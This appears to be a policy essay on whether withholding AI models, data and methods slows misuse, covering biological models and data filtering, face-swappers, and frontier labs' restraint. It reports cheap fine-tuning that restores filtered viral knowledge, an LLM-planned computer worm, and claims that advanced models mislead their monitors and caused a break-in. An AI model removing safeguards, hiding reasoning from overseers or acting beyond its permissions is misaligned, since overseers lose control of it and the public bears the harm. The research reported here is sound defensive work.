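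These figures are for choosing between two people. The program would make many more mistakes when searching a whole population, because most people are heterosexual. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and other critics argued that the program was detecting glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angles rather than fixed facial features. But a government that persecutes gay people could do great harm even with an inaccurate classifier, especially if officials trusted its results.

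Wang and Kosinski wrote that they had thought hard about whether to publish. They published as a warning, because they had used only widely available tools and believed that companies and governments could already do the same. Keeping their classifier private would have protected almost nobody, since anyone with enough labelled photographs could train another on an ordinary computer.

### Small biological models

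Some of the most useful models in biology are also small. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that RoseTTAFold, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Training took four weeks on eight V100s and cost about $10,000 at the time. At the H100 price used earlier for GPT-3, it would now cost about $700.

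Medical researchers use such models to design drugs and vaccines. Moulange and colleagues worried that a state weapons programme or a skilled insider could misuse them, though they knew of no recorded attempt. They thought controlling access to computing would do little to prevent such misuse. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about 270 times the total for RoseTTAFold.

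*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) observes that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a compute limit low enough to include them would cover many developers. Lowering the limit would also make sense only if more compute reliably meant more danger, and researchers know little about how these tools improve with scale.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released since September 2024. The few with a compute estimate used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP for training. An H100 could complete the smallest training run in about four minutes, while renting the compute for the largest would cost around $1.9 million. Epoch AI thinks progress in biology depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

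Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5 percent of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. In the same analysis, a tool's usefulness for misuse did not correlate with how easily people could get it. Developers therefore do not seem to be holding back the more dangerous tools, even though a small academic group could withhold its weights as easily as a large company could.

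### Total compute and added compute

Comparing these cases by compute can be misleading, because some of them use a model that someone else already trained. The total compute behind a result includes the training of every model it builds on. The added compute is only what the latest developer uses.

Training an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours on A100s, according to its developers. Adapting it to depict a particular person takes about 15 minutes on a home computer. The adaptation needs so little compute only because Stable Diffusion's weights are freely available.

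| Result | Added compute | Existing model it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| MegaSyn turned towards toxicity | Under six hours on one ordinary computer | None from outside the company |
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | None |
| Classifier of sexual orientation | Very little | A public face-recognition network |
| Image model of one real person | About 15 minutes on a home computer | Stable Diffusion or Flux |

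For a model that builds on another, the cost C in the delay formula depends on whether the earlier model's weights are available. A copier who can get the weights pays only for the added compute, while one who can't must also pay to train the earlier model. By deciding whether to release the weights, the developer of the expensive earlier model therefore determines how much later misuse will cost, often before anyone has thought of that misuse.

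Hawkins and colleagues found that the number of new models of real people jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released the weights of its image generator, Flux. By December, such models made up 44 percent of the small add-ons for Flux that people uploaded to Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Flux gave people a free and better starting point, which is a likely reason for the increase, though the timing does not prove it.

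*Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a later face-swapper, built on a version of Flux at little added cost. The main stage of training took about 4.5 hours on four H100s, which would cost about $50 to rent. The strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison took nearly 13 days on four older chips.

Some misuse requires no further training. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer worm from the University of Toronto and other institutions that uses a language model to plan its attacks. The model is open-weight, dates from 2025, and fits on a single A100. Clark puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37 percent. The danger came from combining clever software with a model whose developer had already paid for the expensive training. Further training that takes little compute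 can also weaken an open-weight model's safeguards, for example by teaching a biological model what its developers had deliberately left out of its training data.

Cases that build on an expensive model are weak counterexamples to the argument that training costs limit copying. If the developers of image generators had kept their weights private, most people who now make deepfakes could not have afforded to train a substitute. RoseTTAFold and MegaSyn are stronger counterexamples, because their total compute is small and no large developer could have kept them scarce.

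### What restraint can still do

Researchers can still leave out details when a dangerous result takes little compute to reproduce. The public paper on the computer worm does not name the language model used and omits parts of the design. Like the cuts to Urbina's paper, these omissions leave a copier with more to work out. Leaving out details should work best against people who can follow instructions but can't invent the missing steps. As coding agents improve, they may supply more of those steps, at least for programs that a copier can test on a computer.

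Access controls restrict who can use a particular model, even if they cannot stop people from gaining the same ability elsewhere. Urbina and Ekins suggested waiting lists and an API that would limit how many molecules each person could generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that such software helped to make weapons. Voluntary controls need less evidence to justify them than regulation does, but Moulange and colleagues note that running an online service can cost more than a small academic group can afford.

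Shchekotov and colleagues first published a detector for images made by their face-swapper, then made the face-swapper's code public but offered the weights only to approved researchers. A fraudster with some skill and $50 could therefore train another copy, and the detector might not recognise its output. Restricting the weights still excludes people who could run a finished model but not train one. But the researchers say that other public tools already make convincing swaps, so many of those people can use them instead.

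Warning defenders before publishing is useful when they have time to act on the warning. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker privately and publish after the maker has fixed it. Moulange and colleagues recommend a similar way to report problems with biological tools. A developer could then correct or withdraw a tool it hosts, but not the copies that people had downloaded. When OpenAI held back Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, it urged banks to stop using customers' voices as passwords, which they can do without knowing how the cloning works.

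A researcher can also avoid drawing attention to a result. Bostrom uses the term attention hazard for the risk of pointing people towards a harmful idea that is already public. The Urbina paper probably created one. Ekins lists more than a dozen news organisations that covered the paper, including the *Washington Post* and the *Economist*, and most of their readers would never have come across the journal article. Its authors had worked with this kind of software for decades without seeing how someone might misuse it, so others with the same skills may have missed the possibility too.

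### Whether to publish the idea

Many researchers argue that publishing hazardous results that need little compute helps defenders more than attackers. *DeepFaceLab* (2020) presents its face-swapping software partly as a source of realistic fakes for people who build detectors. Shchekotov and colleagues make the same argument for companies that verify identities, which need examples at least as good as an attacker's. Sumsub, an identity-verification company, supported their work and employs one of them, so they have both practical knowledge of the problem and a commercial interest in it.

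Better detection can stop a fraudster from opening a bank account with someone else's face. It does much less for a woman whose colleagues are passing around a fake sexual image of her, because the image can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. Publishing a better face-swapper therefore helps some people at risk and may make things worse for others.

The benefits of the Urbina paper are harder to measure. Filippa Lentzos, one of its authors, hoped it would be "a useful springboard for policy development", and it led to a White House briefing and invitations from government agencies and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. This shows that officials paid attention, but not that anybody became safer. Ekins still asks whether the paper should have been published. The authors could have given many of those briefings privately, but they could not have reached every chemist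 with similar software that way, and those chemists needed to know that their tools could be dangerous.

The opposing view is that keeping an idea secret matters most when the hazard needs little compute. If causing the harm takes no laboratory or factory, the idea may be the only thing a misuser lacks. Secrecy can then protect people well, provided that few others would soon have the same idea, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's Einstein case.

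The Urbina result only partly meets that condition. Specialists had overlooked the idea, but it simply reversed what their program already did, and the conference organisers had suspected enough to ask. Making the molecules would also have remained difficult. Publishing a general warning without the details therefore seems defensible, though a quieter warning might have achieved much of the same effect. By contrast, staying silent could not have contained face-swapping after 2017, because anyone could download the code.

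A researcher who finds a way to cause serious harm has a much stronger reason to stay quiet if the method needs little compute, others are unlikely to discover it soon, and defenders cannot stop it. Leaving out a few settings would not be enough, because a capable reader could learn where to look just from knowing that the result exists. The researcher could instead consult a few people who might develop a defence, and publish nothing until they had one.

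## Withholding data when compute is no obstacle

Many biological models take little compute to train, and their developers often release the weights publicly. Developers worried about misuse can still exclude data on dangerous viruses from training. The model should then be bad at predicting how those viruses work, which should make it safer to release. Some developers have justified publishing their weights this way, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. The safeguard works only if outsiders cannot find the missing data and train the model on them.

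### Why a model needs examples

Biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Proteins with a common ancestor form a family, and evolution has produced many variations within each family. From these variations, the model learns which letters can change without breaking the protein and which tend to change together. It can then estimate how a mutation would affect another member of the family. Genome language models learn in a similar way from the four letters of DNA.

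A model trained without data on a virus's relatives has to rely on patterns common to proteins in general. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a large public protein database and others on the same database without its viral proteins. They then used each model to rank mutations by their effects and calculated the correlation between these rankings and laboratory results. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

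On viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 with the full database but only 0.071 with viruses filtered out. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way. A developer therefore couldn't make up for the missing viral data just by training a bigger model, at least within this range of model sizes.

When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mostly at those families. But most of the overall decline in performance came from a single family that the unfiltered models had predicted unusually well, and the filter made almost no difference for some others. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

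### What developers have left out

Evo 2 is an open-weight genome model from the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, and its partners. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. They wanted to avoid giving everyone a tool for designing human viruses. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without viral sequences or sequences from organisms and toxins on an American government list of dangerous agents. Its developers also stopped it from following prompts about viruses and toxins.

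Leaving out data on viruses also makes a model less useful for medicine. Vaccine designers need to know how a virus might change, and the same knowledge could help someone make the virus more dangerous. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) describes excluding "large swaths of data" as the main option when harmful and beneficial uses overlap like this.

### Two tests of the safeguard

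Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could restore what Evo 2 lacked in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version on public genomes of just over a hundred viruses that infect people and, for comparison, another copy on genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria.

The first test was to predict the genomes of 12 human viruses that the researchers had held back. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed at random would have a perplexity of 4. The original Evo 2 scored 3.83, barely better. The copy trained on human viruses scored 3.55 and the comparison copy 3.73, but with so few genomes the difference between the two copies could be due to chance.

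The second test concerned mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. Given one mutation that helps the virus escape and one that does not, the copy trained on human viruses would pick the right one about 59 percent of the time. The original model did no better than guessing, so the extra training had restored some ability. The copy was still much worse than EVEscape, an existing specialised tool, which scored 80 percent. The researchers did not test whether the model could design viruses.

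*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute, gave a more encouraging result for models trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models, and for some of them they first removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training text. Their stricter filter discarded 8 to 9 percent of documents. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did much worse on questions chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. On one version of the test, they did no better than guessing.

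The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But a filtered model could still answer questions about a document it was given. Someone who already had the right documents would not need to retrain the model, though they could also get the information by reading the documents themselves.

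### Why the results point in different directions

The two studies had different standards for success. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with safeguards that usually fail within a few hundred steps, so lasting 10,000 steps was a large improvement. Black and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 could regain any of its missing ability and found that it regained some.

Even the stronger result is modest in dollar terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands, and suggests that finding good training text might be the harder part. The researchers used documents from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Text that would really help someone make a weapon might be harder to assemble, because recognising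 it takes expertise.

Evo 2 had no such protection, since the genomes Black and colleagues used were already public and in the form a genome model needs. Further training took little compute for both kinds of model, but the available data made Evo 2 easier to retrain.

Black and colleagues could not tell how much of the lost ability they had restored, because nobody has published a version of Evo 2 trained on the withheld sequences as well. Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, so they could measure the recovery. Further training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100, or $79 at $4 an hour. Training that model from scratch would cost about $19,000 at the same rate, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

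The cost of restoring the ability rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better. But $79 could also be more than is needed, because the researchers did not look for the cheapest method. Even training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, restored part of the ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise found that genome models could sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly, and that simple methods could extract some of it without retraining.

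These tests all measure predictions about viruses, and nobody has worked out how much a better score would help someone cause harm. They do show that a filter offers little protection if the weights and the missing data are both public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering then slows or deters misusers rather than blocking them. Retraining still takes some skill, but coding agents can increasingly supply it.

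### Graded access to new data

If anyone can put missing data back into a model, keeping the data out of circulation might work better. In 2025, after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers called for safeguards against harmful uses of biological AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea of keeping data out of circulation into a system of five Biosecurity Data Levels. An overlapping group made the case in *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

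| Level | Data it would cover | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Provider logs and limits downloads |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must also prove who they are |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approved uses only, in a secure computing environment |
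| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. English researchers already study health records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also keep the weights of any model trained there. Otherwise, someone could take away much of what the model had learned from the data without copying the data itself.

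Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules for both private companies and government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar levels of access for the models themselves, with checks on who uses them.

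Several people who wrote the data proposal also helped to write the two studies that retrained biological models, so the studies are not an independent endorsement of it. But the results support the proposal's main point, because the retraining depended on having the missing sequences.

### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious objection is that much of the data is already public. The proposal covers only new data, so it would not have prevented either retraining experiment. Axios's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a related worry that outsiders can fine-tune a carefully filtered model on data that remains online.

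This objection seems to apply most to Level 1. A new genome from a family with thousands of published relatives probably adds little to what a model can already learn, yet logging every download would affect many ordinary researchers. The case for controls is stronger at the upper levels, where new measurements may have no public substitute.

Controls also slow useful work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months to review them. Secure environments are expensive, especially if they need enough chips to train AI models, and small laboratories could not build their own. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared environment.

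Delays would be most harmful at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia author, examines how the proposal would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but scientists may need to share data to recognise the outbreak in the first place. An exemption would help only if laboratories could use it immediately, without waiting for the board to meet.

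Vague definitions are another problem. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which people will judge differently, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities, but nobody has written those lists yet. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on the proposal, told Axios that developers have "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks".

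The upper levels may also not cover the right data. The proposal assumes that models need functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does, because a genome alone reveals too little about how the virus will behave. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. If future models can learn the rest from public genomes, restricting the measurements will protect much less.

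### When withheld data protects people

Withholding data works best when the data are new, expensive to measure and held by only a few groups. If they are new, nobody can download a public copy. Thousands of laboratories can read a genome, so keeping one secret may achieve little. Measuring how hundreds of changes affect a virus takes living material, equipment and months of skilled work, and cheaper chips don't provide any of those. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a chapter of the National Academies' report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Much of the data a more capable model would need may therefore not exist yet, which would give governments a chance to set rules before anyone publishes them.

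The number of holders matters because one public copy ends the protection, as the Brown students' release did for GPT-2. According to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with two of the proposal's authors, most of the data in the upper levels comes from the United States. American rules could therefore cover much of it at first, but would need other countries' cooperation to last.

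Even when compute is no obstacle, withholding data would mainly hinder people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Here, that means people who could carry out a design but could not run the research programme needed to find one.

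## How restraint moved from small findings to frontier models

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, two students could copy it with about $50,000 of computing. The leading laboratories now apply most of their restraint to models that cost millions of dollars to train, which is roughly where restraint should work best if training cost is a barrier to copying. They have also begun to withhold methods and research findings, which protects their investment in research and mainly slows rivals rich enough to use the information.

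### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, two weeks after publishing the paper about it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. The model was so large and expensive to run that mainly big companies would have benefited from a free copy. And OpenAI could cut off customers who used GPT-3 for spam or harassment, but could not take back weights people had downloaded.

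The point about big companies looks doubtful in hindsight. In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words would cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's paid service, compared with $240 in computing to run BLOOM. However, even a very strong computer science graduate might need three months to set BLOOM up. Free weights could have helped small businesses, but also spammers, which makes misuse the more convincing reason for withholding them.

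OpenAI still described GPT-3 in enough detail for Meta to copy it, but did not do this for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams, but not its size, its training compute, the hardware, or how OpenAI built the dataset. The stated reasons are "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

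A follower therefore had to work out the design and settings for itself. But OpenAI revealed that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A rival deciding whether to pay for a large training run could infer that the result would be fairly predictable.

In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that releasing weaker models was good because it stops a few companies from controlling the technology. He thought that at some level of capability, though, releasing a model would become "obviously irresponsible". Asked whether this was why OpenAI had stopped releasing its models, he replied that they were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason, and that the field was in a "competitive phase".

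Sutskever's test for withholding a model was its capability, not its training cost. Large language models that cost more to train are usually more capable, so applying either test would mostly mean withholding the same models. The results would differ for a model that was cheap to train but good at designing poisons.

Competition can also push a company towards openness, because a good free substitute makes its secrecy less valuable. After DeepSeek released a strong free model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Fortune (2025) quoted Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks, who thought that the value was moving from models to the applications that customers build with them. OpenAI published its free gpt-oss models that August.

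### Papers that came out late

A laboratory can also publish a result in full after a delay. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind the paper on its model Gopher nine months earlier. He thought both laboratories were partly trying to delay wide access to a powerful model. He also thought both delays probably slowed copying significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

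The first open equivalent of GPT-3 appeared 23 months after the paper. If Meta and others started work only because of the paper, publishing it four months earlier would have brought that model forward by up to four months. Delaying a paper also slows companies that cost doesn't stop, such as Google, whose main obstacle was not knowing that a model like GPT-3 was worth building.

In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70 percent chance that the top three developers would publish less openly in future. The GPT-4 report appeared a few months later. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing interviews with seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules too. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the story, "strategic" papers on generative AI were now held for six months, and researchers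 often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

The six-month wait is shorter than the delay Cottier estimated for Gopher, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the rules help researchers by telling them early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. But readers can't tell from the number of papers whether the most useful ones are missing.

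### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from nearly all its customers. It was Anthropic's most capable model so far and was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations, called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their programs first. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others.

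Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The purpose was therefore to give the software industry time to prepare, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The value of that time depended on how soon another developer matched the model and on how the members used the time.

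A small hospital could not use Mythos Preview to inspect its own software, but it would benefit if Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows. Anthropic had to choose which defenders got a head start, so programs whose makers were outside the group had less protection.

Anthropic restricted this level of capability only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from attacking infrastructure or getting help with dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards removed, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic had moved from restricting the model to restricting some of its uses, which lets far more people benefit but depends on the safeguards working.

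### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's development of better AI. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

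METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, that figure fell to 1.4.

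METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't see it. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they affected METR's findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

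These redactions slow down other large developers, who could save part of the cost of exploration if they knew which experiments had worked. They don't protect against a fraud gang, as withholding a model's weights can, because a gang could not afford to use a better recipe for training frontier models. Whether slowing rival developers also protects the public depends on whether they would be less careful than Anthropic, or whether faster progress is dangerous whoever makes it.

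The redactions hide the pace of progress as well as the methods behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. He regretted the redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the assessment at all. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. But other researchers could then have tried to settle it.

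Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. In August it reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing that estimate probably would not have helped a competitor train a better model.

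### Keeping models inside the company

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now want to go further than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. They were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

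Outsiders could still benefit if a company kept a model internal. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and other mathematicians can use the proof without access to the model. Mills describes a similar proposal in which companies would offer products for particular fields, such as science or business, instead of a general model.

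Keeping a model internal offers less protection against harm that the model itself causes. Mills attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models, so by her account withholding their weights did not protect that company. Her sources also told her that advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead the people monitoring them about it. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

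### Safety or competition

A company may hide how a powerful model works to protect the public or to protect its profits. One way to tell these motives apart is to look for restraint that costs the company money.

| What the developer held back | Did it hinder competitors? | Did it cost sales? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's weights | Yes | No, OpenAI sold access |
| GPT-4's design and training details | Yes | No, OpenAI sold access |
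| Google DeepMind's "strategic" papers | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, they could not distil it | Probably |
| Evidence in METR's assessment | Yes | No |

Only the Mythos Preview case is hard to explain by competition alone. Customers would have paid for the model, but Anthropic instead paid for the Glasswing members to use it. Even that evidence is imperfect. Computing capacity was scarce that spring, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone, and news coverage of a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity.

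Three former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the laboratory was especially reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look bad, and it reportedly blocked one that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4. Blocking such a paper protects DeepMind's reputation, but it is difficult to see what danger it prevents. DeepMind reportedly also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The laboratory said it gives other companies time to fix such flaws before publishing them, which is a reasonable policy if the paper eventually appears.

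A company's motives for withholding a result matter more for predicting its next decision than for judging that one. If OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details for commercial reasons, the secrecy may still have delayed some misuse. But a company that keeps secrets mainly for profit is likely to stop when secrecy is no longer profitable, even if the danger remains. It would also have little commercial reason to withhold a cheap, hazardous result unrelated to its products.

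### Rules for small projects and large ones

Academic conferences, where many small-scale results appear, mostly encourage disclosure. NeurIPS asks authors to complete a checklist on whether their code and data are available, how much compute they used and what harm the work might do. One question concerns safeguards for models and datasets with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer no and explain why, and reviewers can refer a worrying paper for an ethics review. ICML requires a statement about the work's impact on society, but its template includes a stock sentence for authors who see nothing that needs highlighting.

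This suits most small projects, since withholding a harmless result protects nobody and makes it harder to check. It gives much less guidance to researchers whose hazardous result takes few resources to produce. Urbina and his colleagues first had to decide for themselves how much to reveal about their toxic molecules. Neither conference's standard questions cover how easily a reader could copy the result or how soon someone else would find it, though both would affect whether withholding details was worthwhile.

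Legislators have drawn a sharper line between small and large models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the Commission to fine developers from August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

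California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must publish a report on each one before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

At the H100 price used earlier, a training run at the European threshold would cost about $19 million, and one at the Californian threshold about $190 million. Both laws require developers to disclose more about an expensive model than about a cheap one, but neither orders them to withhold anything. Both are based on the assumption that a model needs more care if it took more compute to train.

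That assumption leaves out hazards that need little compute. RoseTTAFold, the protein model, took about 27,000 times less compute than the European threshold. It would be exempt anyway, because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission can classify models below the threshold as systemic risks, but again only if they are general-purpose, which excludes specialised biological tools. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The $50 face-swapper built on Flux used far less than that.

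California's threshold may also exclude many expensive models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 did not exceed it, so they are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still need to publish a framework if its strongest models exceed the threshold, but the law's reporting duties for new frontier models would not cover most of its releases.

### Outside scrutiny

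Secrecy can make a model harder to misuse and also harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-4, some researchers complained that they could not design safeguards against its dangers without knowing how it worked, according to a report from *The Verge* reproduced on downes.ca. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in the training set. Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell, for example, whether a model solved a test problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

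Others worry about the loss to science. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release work like AlphaFold as readily under its new rules. Her company builds AI tools for scientists and so benefits from other people's papers, but so do many university laboratories. Cottier, by contrast, expected more closed publication to be beneficial overall, because he was more worried about how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread.

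Developers can keep their methods secret and still publish what they know about a model's risks. Anthropic released a 244-page document on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, its first such document for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Google DeepMind's list of publications for spring 2026 includes papers on testing whether AI systems would sabotage their users' work or scheme against them. Such papers help other developers make their models safer without explaining how to train a stronger one.

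Companies mostly publish about risks voluntarily, and not always promptly. In 2024 Google and other developers promised at an international summit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the usual document on how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. The delay would hardly have slowed a competitor, but it left the first users without information about the risks.

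Independent reviewers with private access can supply some of the missing scrutiny. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR could read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

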